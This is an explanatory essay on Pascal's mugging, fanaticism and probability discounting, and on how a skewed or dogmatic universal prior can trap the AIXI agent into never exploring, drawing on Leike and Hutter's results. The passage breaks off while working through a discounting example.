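# Why Ignoring Small Probabilities Does Not Correct a Skewed Prior

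## Expected utility, priors and the problem of tiny probabilities

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. Its inputs are how probable the agent thinks each outcome is and how much the agent values that outcome. Much recent work in decision theory deals with one way this can go wrong, which is that a wildly improbable outcome can determine a decision because the stakes are so high. Philosophers and others have proposed rules to prevent this. An agent can also go wrong by starting out with far too much confidence in something false, and whether the same rules help there is a separate question.

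### Probabilities before and after evidence

A hypothesis is a claim about how the world is, for instance that a certain patient has a certain disease. For a Bayesian, the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis measures how strongly the agent believes it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certain). The agent's prior is the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Its posterior is those probabilities after it has updated them on evidence. To get from one to the other the agent also needs the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

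P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, P(E | H) the likelihood of evidence E, P(E) the overall probability of that evidence, and P(H | E) the posterior.

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, works through a medical case. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and a blood test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. John takes the 2.5% as his prior and tests positive. Out of 1,000 people, 25 have the disease, and about 24 of them test positive. About 49 of the 975 healthy people also test positive. So only about 24 of the 73 positive results come from sick people, and John's posterior is roughly 33%. Although the test is fairly accurate, he is probably healthy because his prior was so low. If his prior had been 50%, the same result would have raised it to 95%.

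The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating in two steps. The agent first assigns probability zero to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Scaling preserves ratios, so if the agent thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another before, they still do. Evidence therefore changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only when it was more probable under one than under the other.

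This procedure does not determine which prior the agent should start with. Many priors obey the laws of probability, and two agents who update correctly can reach very different conclusions because they started with very different priors. Bayesians call this the problem of the priors, and they disagree about how to answer it. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, typically that an agent should spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

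### From belief to choice

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The sum is over every possible outcome o of option X. Under the theory, the agent should take the option with the highest total.

The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or 10 lives in expectation, so if utility is measured by lives saved, expected utility theory favours B. Many people could accept that. But the theory favours Charity Z over A just as strongly, because Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people and so also saves 10 lives in expectation. A donor who follows the theory and chooses Z over A lets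 someone die for a chance that will almost certainly save no one.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reviews two arguments for expected utility theory. The long-run argument is that, over many gambles, the average gain is very likely to come close to the expected utility of each. The axiomatic argument is that a set of plausible-looking constraints on preference together entail that the agent maximises the expectation of some utility function. The long-run argument fails for the gambles that cause trouble for the theory, those with tiny probabilities of vast gains. If a gamble pays off so rarely that even a billion years of playing it will almost surely bring nothing, then maximising expected utility is almost surely the worse policy, and the argument would count against it.

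### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the simulated world we live in to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high. The stranger's number, with a fourth arrow, is far larger still.

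Bostrom (2009) retells the story with specific numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers a deal to Pascal, whose wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day (1 util) to him. Pascal maximises expected utility, his utility has no upper limit, and he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000. The mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

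A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. Pascal's expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils, less the 1 util in his wallet, so he hands over the wallet. This calculation uses only finite quantities, whereas Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God, rests on an infinite reward. A doubter can blame the wager's strange conclusion on the infinity. Bostrom's Pascal tries the same objection, and the mugger replies that his powers are strictly finite.

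The obvious answer to the mugger is that a bigger promise deserves less belief. Kosonen credits Peter Baumann with the more precise claim that the probability of the mugger delivering should fall faster than the promised utility rises. Bostrom's mugger gets round this by asking Pascal for a single probability that covers any promise, however generous, and Pascal gives him one. A more careful agent would refuse, but whether refusing is enough depends on how quickly the agent's prior falls as the promises grow.

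Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, is an influential way of setting priors, but its priors fall too slowly to offset ever larger promises. It penalises a hypothesis according to the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A program of n bits multiplies the prior by 2⁻ⁿ, so 20 bits already mean odds of about a million to one against. Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) compares this penalty with the mugger's promise. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol of lives, or 10¹⁰⁰. If the full story of his powers takes more than 332 bits to specify, its prior is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the offer is worth less than one life in expectation. If he instead offers a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the hypothesis would have to take something like a googol bits to specify for the penalty to cancel the promise. It takes far fewer, because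 a short program can compute a googolplex, so the larger promise barely increases the penalty.

Yudkowsky points out that Bostrom's figure is too small by this test, since he would readily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. The criticism is fair, but the two stories need different assumptions. Bostrom's needs an agent who makes the mistake of committing to a probability before hearing the offer, while Yudkowsky's needs only a prior based on description length, so it works even on an agent who avoids that mistake.

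The stranger might instead kill the people only if he *does* get his five dollars, but with finite stakes, this possibility cancels out his threat only if the two probabilities match exactly. Any slight difference between them, once multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky grants that appealing to an opposite possibility does defeat Pascal's original wager, where every god has a rival offering the opposite terms and all the rewards are infinite.

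The agent can get into this trouble without a mugger, by thinking of the hypotheses itself. If the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum of utility times probability over all the hypotheses never settles on a value. According to an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, Peter de Blanc proved that an agent's expected utilities are undefined if it gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis and the finite utilities it assigns to what it might observe have no upper limit. A prior that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis is called a universal prior.

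### Fanaticism and three remedies

Philosophers use the name fanaticism for the general principle behind the mugging. In Kosonen's formulation it has a positive and a negative half:

- For any probability p > 0 and any finite utility u, there is some utility U large enough that a probability p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain.
- For any probability p > 0 and any finite negative utility −u, there is some −U bad enough that a probability p of −U, and otherwise nothing, is worse than −u for certain.

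Anyone who maximises expected utility with no limit on utility accepts both. The gamble's expected utility is p × U, so it beats the sure thing, worth u, whenever U exceeds u ÷ p. Such a U always exists because utility has no limit.

Rejecting the principle outright creates difficulties of its own. Kosonen takes an example from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a central paper on the subject. A man has one year to live. The devil offers him instead a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise, and he accepts. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks favorable, but after some 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to enjoy his 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years.

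To get off this path, he must at some point turn down an enormous gain for the sake of a minute difference in risk, or else deny transitivity, which requires that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects is fanatical ("reckless", in their terms), is timid about such gains, or gives up transitivity. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that an agent who avoids fanaticism may also have to let its choices depend on remote events it cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. These results do not prove that Pascal should hand over his wallet, but they explain why people who are sure he should refuse have looked for several different remedies.

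Three remedies matter here. Probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold t as zero and then maximises expected utility, as Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed for the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet with an infinite expected payoff. Bounded utility limits utility to a finite maximum and minimum, so past a certain point a larger promised payoff adds almost no utility. The leverage penalty, which Yudkowsky develops from a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, divides the prior probability of a hypothesis by roughly the number of people the agent could affect if it were true.

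### Two different faults

Suppose now that John is convinced he is ill. The disease is as rare as before, but for no good reason his prior for having it is 97.5%. He tests negative. By Bayes' rule, his posterior is (0.975 × 0.05) ÷ (0.975 × 0.05 + 0.025 × 0.95), or about 67%. Treatment would reduce his utility by 1, and going without it would reduce his utility by 10 if he has the disease. Refusing treatment therefore has an expected loss of 6.7, compared with 1 for accepting it, so he accepts. Had he started from the true rate of 2.5%, the negative test would have lowered his probability of having the disease to about 0.1%, and he would have refused treatment.

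John's case involves no tiny probabilities or vast stakes. He updated correctly and maximised expected utility correctly, yet he is taking medicine he almost certainly does not need, because of the weight he gives to a hypothesis with modest stakes. Pascal's case is nearly the reverse. He is hardly gullible in assigning a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and the trouble starts only when he multiplies it by the vast reward the mugger promises.

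John has a skewed prior, one that gives a bad hypothesis far more weight than any good reason supports. A bad hypothesis is a false one that leads the agent to choose badly when it carries enough weight. Calling such a prior a fault means rejecting strict subjective Bayesianism, which would accept John's probabilities because they are coherent. In his case, the population rate provides an independent standard, but an agent whose hypotheses are about its whole world may have no such standard.

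| | Ordinary stakes | Vast stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low weight** | The hypothesis hardly affects the choice, and no remedy is necessary. | Pascal's mugging. This is the target of probability discounting, bounded utility and the leverage penalty alike. |
| **High weight** | John's conviction that he is ill. None of the three remedies has this target. | A well-supported danger of catastrophe, or a skewed prior whose bad hypothesis also involves huge gains or losses. None of the three has this target. |

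High weight is not a fault in itself, and the bottom right cell contains some hypotheses that an agent should act on. Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term "Pascal's mugging" for a related reason. People began using it to object to any proposal with high stakes, whether or not its probability was low.

A remedy can also affect cells of the table other than the one it was designed for. A ceiling on utility applies to probable outcomes as well as improbable ones, and a leverage penalty lowers the prior of any hypothesis on which the agent could affect very many people, however high that prior was. So the table alone cannot show how the three rules affect a skewed prior.

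The question came up in a 2015 LessWrong discussion titled *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*. AIXI is a mathematical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior and is too demanding for any computer to run. The discussion concerned a result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which describes a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to a given policy unless the policy's expected future rewards fall too close to zero. One reader wondered whether this resembled Pascal's mugging, and whether it would help to have AIXI ignore probabilities below, say, 10⁻⁹. Another answered that ignoring them would not help, because the troublesome world would have "a weirdly high probability".

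That two-sentence answer covers one remedy. The larger question is whether any of the three rules can reduce the influence of a bad hypothesis that a skewed prior has made probable. If none can, the agent might instead seek more evidence, test its decision against many priors, use a set of probabilities rather than a single one, or start with a better prior.

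## A prior that gives one bad hypothesis too much weight

John could have checked his prior against the population rate, but AIXI has no equivalent. Marcus Hutter, who defined the agent in 2000, gave it a formula for setting its prior. The formula leaves only the choice of programming language open, and an unlucky choice can put most of the weight on a single bad hypothesis.

### How the programming language sets the weights

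AIXI acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Whatever determines those observations and rewards, given the actions so far, is the agent's environment. It could be a chess opponent, a maze or a whole physical universe. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so its hypotheses are environments, and it considers every one that a computer program could simulate. Each gets its weight from the length penalty of Solomonoff induction:

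w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here ν is an environment, w(ν) is its prior probability, and K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of its shortest program. Adding up the forecasts of all the environments, each multiplied by its weight, gives a mixture called ξ:

ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

For any plan of action, ξ gives the probability of each possible series of observations and rewards. AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward under ξ, takes that plan's first action, uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on the observation and reward it receives, and plans again. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the total finite. The value of a plan is this total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and a policy that earns 0.1 in every round has a value of 0.1.

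This approach looks very safe for an agent that knows little about its environment. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with accompanying software for experimenting with such agents, the only strong assumption is that the true environment is among the hypotheses. That assumption is easy to satisfy when the hypotheses include every computable environment.

But a universal prior guarantees each environment on the list only a positive weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the weights must also sum to no more than 1. The true environment's weight can still be arbitrarily small, and a false one's can be anything below 1, so a universal prior can be badly skewed.

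The formula with K does not rule this out, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. (Strictly, it depends on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.) One language might have a single short command for some bizarre environment but need long programs for ordinary ones. If one environment's shortest program is n bits shorter than another's, its weight is 2^n times as large.

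The choice of language does limited harm to an agent that only makes predictions. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is put in front of it. With a 200-bit interpreter, switching languages lengthens any environment's shortest program by at most 200 bits. Mathematicians call this an invariance theorem. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits that some program generates, it makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in mistakes, so changing the language raises that limit only by a constant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a related reply to the complaint that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of language, namely that the different priors converge as more data come in.

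A forecaster sees the same data whatever it predicts. Someone who is nearly certain that it will never rain again will still see the rain when it falls. An agent's data, however, depend partly on its actions, and Leike and Hutter show that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### The Heaven and Hell case

An example with two environments, Heaven and Hell, shows why. Stuart Armstrong opened the 2015 LessWrong discussion with this example, though without the specific numbers used here. In each round the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a small reward r = 0.1 in both environments. In Heaven, the other action always gives a reward of 1. In Hell, taking the other action once makes the reward 0 in that round and every later one, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent is in Heaven, but its prior assigns probability 0.05 to Heaven and 0.95 to Hell.

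Taking the safe action forever has a value of 0.1 in either environment. Trying the other action has an expected value of

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

so the agent takes the safe action. Planning to play safe for a while and switch later is no better, since it only swaps 0.1 for 0.05 at a later date. The discount rate makes no difference either.

The agent then receives its 0.1. Both environments predicted exactly that, so the likelihood is 1 under each, and by Bayes' rule

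P(Hell | reward of 0.1) = (0.95 × 1) ÷ (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.95

The agent starts the next round with the same probabilities, so it makes the same choice. After a million rounds, it has collected 100,000 units of reward when it could have had a million. All its forecasts have been correct, and it still gives Hell a probability of 0.95. Trying the other action once would have ruled out Hell, because it would have produced a reward of 1, which is impossible there.

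Armstrong's condition for this outcome is that the odds of Hell to Heaven exceed 1/r, which is 10 to 1 here. Odds above 9 to 1 are enough, because the other action is worth exactly P(Heaven) and the agent avoids it whenever P(Heaven) is below 0.1. A prior of 0.95 for Hell and 0.05 for Heaven gives odds of 19 to 1. The table shows how small a difference in program length produces odds of this size for an agent whose only hypotheses are Heaven and Hell.

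| Extra length of Heaven's shortest program | Odds of Hell to Heaven | Value of the other action | What the agent does when the safe action pays 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Tries the other action at once |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 0.11 | Tries the other action at once |
| 4 bits | 16 to 1 | 0.059 | Plays safe forever |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.001 | Plays safe forever |

The second and third rows differ by one bit, but in one case the agent discovers Heaven in the first round and in the other it never does.

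One reader of Armstrong's post asked whether the agent is doing anything stupid, since it might really be too dangerous to find out. If the 0.95 were well founded, the reader would be right, and anyone in the agent's place should play safe. Another reader pointed out that the same caution would stop a person from experimenting with suicide, which is good, and from experimenting with abandoning a religion, which may not be. Armstrong answered that the problem is the number itself, because the choice of language has made Hell artificially probable. That seems right, but nobody could tell from an agent's behavior alone whether it had excellent grounds for its 0.95 or got the figure from a quirk of its programming language.

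### The dogmatic prior

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, noticed that the example only works in a world where the safe action gives a reward of 0.1. If AIXI ran in the real world with this prior, it would soon receive some other reward, which would refute both Hell and Heaven.

He suggested a Hell designed to make an AIXI do nothing but print "I am stupid". The agent's prior gives a small weight ε to the ordinary universal prior and the rest to this Hell. As long as the agent keeps printing that line, Hell returns the observations and rewards that the ordinary universal prior would predict, so no ordinary experience can refute this Hell. If the agent ever prints anything else, it gets 0 reward forever. Armstrong agreed that the example was more general than his own.

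Dai's version is close to the construction that Leike and Hutter use for their main result, Theorem 7. Theirs works for any policy π that a program can carry out, sensible or not. It starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε, and defines a new environment ν by two rules:

- As long as every action so far is one that π would have taken, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
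- From the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 in every round.

Because ξ and π are both things a program can work with, ν already belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. Nobody has to add it to the list of hypotheses. Only its weight has to change, and the new mixture changes it drastically:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This mixture is still universal because every environment had a weight above zero in ξ, and multiplying that weight by ε/2 leaves it above zero. The weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows. The odds of ν to ξ are 1 to ε, the same ratio as in Armstrong's condition.

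Now suppose that the agent has followed π so far, and call its history h. By the first rule, ν and ξ gave this history the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is

½ν(h) ÷ (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

The result does not depend on the history. With ε = 0.01, the weight of ν is about 0.990 at the start and still about 0.990 after a million rounds, whatever the agent has seen. The remaining 0.0099 belongs to ξ. Within ξ the agent still learns normally, moving weight towards the environments that fit its experience. It may become very good at predicting what happens when it follows π, but its experience gives it no evidence about whether leaving π leads to hell.

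That leaves the comparison of values. If the agent keeps to π, then ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value of staying is simply what the ordinary mixture expects from π. If the agent takes any other action, ν contributes nothing, and ξ contributes at most its own weight times the maximum value of 1:

value of leaving ≤ 0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If π's expected value under the ordinary mixture ξ is more than 0.01, then π's action is the only optimal one. Suppose π earns 0.1 per round. The agent keeps following π even if ξ assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that deviating would bring a reward of 1 in every later round, because the agent values that prospect at less than a tenth of the value of following π.

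The theorem's guarantee that the agent sticks to π holds only while π's expected future reward, under ξ and given the history so far, is above ε. Below that, the agent has little left to lose and may try something else, but it may also keep following π. For example, if the best alternative has an expected reward of 0.5 under ξ, switching to it is worth about 0.005 to the agent, so the agent keeps following π until π's expected reward falls below that.

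Dai thought a trainer could eventually use the clause to free the agent, by giving it no reward until the reward it expected from following π fell below ε. But if ε was very small, it might be impossible to punish the agent consistently enough, because an occasional stray reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray striking the hardware, could keep its expectations above that threshold.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives some simple tasks in which such an agent does badly. In one, the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly and 0 for each miss. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, it averages one third per bit, while random guessing would average one half. The agent can also get stuck on any slot machine in a row of them, as long as that machine's average payout is above zero. *AIXIjs* also demonstrates a dogmatic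 prior that stops a Bayesian agent from exploring.

Leike and Hutter point out that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not only AIXI, provided the environments respond to what the agent does and the prior's weights can be set freely. They mention one notable exception. The Bayesian policy approaches the best possible one in a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any situation it has left, and where it looks ever further ahead. No mistake is permanent in such a class, so it contains no hell that a skewed prior could give too much weight.

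### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Corollary 8 of the paper shows that, for any computable policy π and any margin, however small, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI performs within that margin of π in every environment. The escape clause, which lets the agent abandon a policy that has become hopeless, therefore does little to save AIXI's reputation as the ideal intelligent agent.

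The proof uses the fact that later rewards count for less. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and each round counts for 99% of the one before. Everything after round 459 then makes up less than 1% of the total. There are only finitely many histories of up to 459 rounds, because the agent has finitely many actions and can receive finitely many percepts. After each of these histories, the expected reward from π under ξ is still positive, so some positive ε is smaller than all of these expected rewards. With the dogmatic prior for that ε, the escape clause cannot apply in the first 459 rounds, so any departure from π can affect less than 1% of the total.

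For agents that care only about a fixed number of rounds, Corollary 9 shows that every policy is an AIXI for some choice of language, with no margin needed. For any policy, some universal mixture makes its action the only optimal one in every round, as long as the agent has followed that policy so far.

Another construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal. It uses a language in which every program begins with a string of random bits, one for each round of the agent's life. These bits scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so the rewards have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Like a skewed prior, this fault results from the freedom to choose the language, but it does not depend on a single bad hypothesis.

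These results affect several claims people had made for AIXI, including that it has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages the value a policy achieves in each computable environment, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI by definition maximises this average under its own prior, so it gets the top score if the test uses that prior. If the test uses a different one, AIXI is no longer guaranteed the top score. Whatever universal prior the test uses, there is another universal prior with which AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Armstrong's phrase "arbitrarily stupid" refers to this.

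Keeping the agent fixed and skewing the test's weights can also produce a low score. For any given AIXI, we can define an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.999, the agent scores no more than 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable choice of test, even a policy of doing nothing scores as almost maximally intelligent.

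This second result is awkward for critics of the dogmatic prior as well as for admirers of AIXI. An agent with a sensible prior and an agent with the dogmatic prior each score badly on a test built from the other's prior, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either test. Calling the dogmatic prior skewed therefore requires a standard from outside the theory, such as the stipulation in the Heaven and Hell case that the agent is really in Heaven.

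Another claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any other that supposedly improves on it, there is a computable environment that gives both the same rewards until their actions first differ, then rewards the first policy forever and gives the other nothing.

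AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every environment. In 2010, Laurent Orseau showed that for any universal prior, good or bad, there are environments in which AIXI eventually stops exploring and falls permanently short of the best policy. In the version of his theorem in *AIXIjs*, the shortfall is half the range of possible values. With a dogmatic prior, the agent may also act badly from the start, and whoever chooses the language can choose what it does instead of acting optimally. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. The agent in the Heaven and Hell case is a small counterexample to the general principle, since it gives Heaven a probability of 0.05 and never behaves optimally there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical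 gold standard but acknowledges that a bad universal prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal action.

As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's reward is still guaranteed to converge to the true value. The agent that plays safe in Heaven estimates the reward of its safe action correctly from the first round. But it is wrong about the action it doesn't take, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration, which adding an exploration component can alleviate.

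### Would it help to ignore small probabilities?

Several readers of Armstrong's post thought of Pascal's mugging, which is similar in that an agent gives something up because of a threat it has never seen anyone carry out. One reader compared the dogmatic agent to people who sacrifice someone every day so that the sun will rise. The sun rises, as it would have anyway, and they never learn that the sacrifices are pointless.

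The threshold of 10⁻⁹ would exclude nothing in the Heaven and Hell case, although the likeness made it natural to propose. The smallest probability in that case is Heaven's 0.05, which is 50 million times the threshold, and the harm comes from the probability of 0.95. The reader who rejected the proposal called instead for "a principled way of choosing the prior".

The stakes are also far smaller than the 10¹⁸ happy days that Bostrom's mugger offered. In Heaven, the other action yields only ten times as much reward as the safe one, and in Hell the agent loses at most 0.1 per round.

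It is possible to set out the reasoning that traps the agent as a series of numbered steps, so that it is clear what a remedy would have to change:

1. The agent gets its probabilities by updating its prior with Bayes' rule, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Its prior gives a high probability to a bad hypothesis. The figure is 0.95 in the Heaven and Hell case and about 0.99 for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01.
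3. The stakes are ordinary. Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
4. As long as the agent keeps to its present course, the bad hypothesis predicts what it will experience exactly as well as the true one does.
5. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change their relative probability. Given step 4, the bad hypothesis therefore stays as probable, relative to the true one, as the prior made it.
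6. With the probabilities at that level, keeping to the present course has a higher expected utility than leaving it.
7. So the agent keeps to its course, and never obtains the evidence that would expose the bad hypothesis.

Step 5 follows from Bayes' rule. Steps 2, 3 and 4 describe the agent's situation, and some can be true while others are false. John's prior satisfied step 2, but step 4 was false of him because a healthy person and a sick one have different chances of a negative test. A second negative result would have lowered his probability of being sick from 67% to about 10%, and a third would have lowered it to less than 1%, at which point he would have stopped taking the medicine. Step 6 depends on the particular numbers. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.04 instead of 0.1, the agent would try the other action in the first round, even with the same skewed prior, and find out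 that it was in Heaven.

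## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Probability discounting changes only how the agent compares its options. The agent still gets its probabilities from Bayes' rule, but it ignores those below the threshold t when it makes the comparison.

According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that cases with a very small probability be ignored. He wrote that they "must be neglected and counted for nulls". His proposal was prompted by the St. Petersburg game, in which the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds $1 to the expected prize (a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of $2ⁿ), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

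Buffon and Condorcet later proposed numerical thresholds for "very small". Both based them on death rates, since sensible people do not worry about the chance of dying in the next day. The idea then had few followers until two philosophers revived it. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argued that a rational agent need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability, because any rule for a practical activity must allow some tolerance. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this with a builder whose plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, and who does just as good a job with one that is 2 mm too wide or too narrow.

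Smith treats ignoring small probabilities as optional, but Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that it is required because we only live once. Someone who maximises expected utility may be very likely to have a life that goes badly, with no long run in which a rare huge payoff makes up for it. Monton would pay $50 for the St. Petersburg game, which amounts to counting only the first fifty tosses.

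| Threshold | Where it comes from | Longest program that survives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon: the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 13 bits |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet: the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | 17 bits |
| 1 in 1 billion | The suggestion for AIXI in the 2015 LessWrong discussion | 29 bits |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A price of $50 for the St. Petersburg game | 50 bits |

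The last column applies each threshold to AIXI's length-based weights. Even with the most permissive threshold, an agent that cut off its prior would keep only the environments that its programming language happens to describe in about fifty bits or fewer, which is about six characters of typed text.

Monton's reason for discounting does not help an agent with a skewed prior. In the Heaven and Hell case, the agent assigns a 95% probability to the other action ruining its entire future, so avoiding a high probability of ruin would mean playing safe.

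### What the agent leaves out

Kosonen distinguishes several versions of the rule, which differ in what the small probabilities are probabilities of:

- In naive discounting, the agent takes each option separately, drops every outcome of that option with a probability below t, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. The option's value is then Σ p(o) × u(o) ÷ Σ p(o), with both sums over the outcomes that have p(o) ≥ t.
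- In state discounting, the agent drops states instead of outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as being in Heaven. The agent supposes that no state with a probability below t is the actual one, rescales the rest, and works out expected utility from those.
- In tail discounting, the agent ranks the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end, and rescales what is left in the middle.

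In each version, the agent then picks the option with the highest resulting value.

Let t be 1 in 10,000, the highest threshold in the table, and put the agent back in the original Heaven and Hell case. Its probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 are nowhere near the threshold, so under naive and state discounting the other action is still worth 0.05 and the agent still plays safe. Under tail discounting it is worth

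(0.05 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.0499

which is slightly less than before. The agent removes the same amount from both ends, and this takes a larger share of the good outcome because the good outcome was the less probable one.

A much higher threshold would not help the agent either. Excluding Hell would require a threshold above 0.95, which would also exclude Heaven. Naive and state discounting both remove the least probable hypotheses first, so a threshold high enough to remove one hypothesis also removes every less probable one. When the prior is badly skewed, the bad hypothesis is the most probable, so it is always removed last.

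### The survivors gain weight

If the agent removes hypotheses with a total probability of d and rescales the rest, a survivor with weight w ends up with

w ÷ (1 − d)

which is more than w whenever d is above zero. So a bad hypothesis that clears the threshold comes out heavier than it went in. Its odds against the other survivors stay the same, because the agent divides all of them by the same number, while its odds against everything the agent removed become infinite.

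The remaining hypotheses often gain very little probability. If the agent drops hypotheses that add up to 0.001, the probability of a Hell rises from 0.95 to about 0.951. Under state discounting, this rescaling cannot affect the choice because it multiplies every option's value by the same factor.

Naive discounting is different, because the agent may drop more from one option than from another. Kosonen gives an example with a threshold of 0.03, in which utility equals dollars. Option A pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Option B is the same except that in one state, with probability 0.01, it pays $100 instead of $10, so B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. The probability of $100 is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B, both below the threshold, so the agent ignores that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities. It values A at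 0.50 × 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 5.05, and B at 0.49 × 10 ÷ 0.98, or 5. It prefers A because it drops more probability from B, and the rescaling then gives B a higher chance of paying nothing.

### When the threshold removes the truth

So far discounting has merely failed to free an agent that was already stuck. It can also trap one that would have got out. Suppose the probability of Heaven is only 10⁻¹⁰, Hell has all the rest, and the safe action pays 10⁻¹² per round. This prior is far more skewed than the original one, but the safe action is now so poor that the agent has almost nothing to lose. The other action is worth

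10⁻¹⁰ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) × 0 = 10⁻¹⁰

or a hundred times as much as the safe one. An agent that does not discount tries it in the first round, receives a reward of 1, and knows from then on that it is in Heaven.

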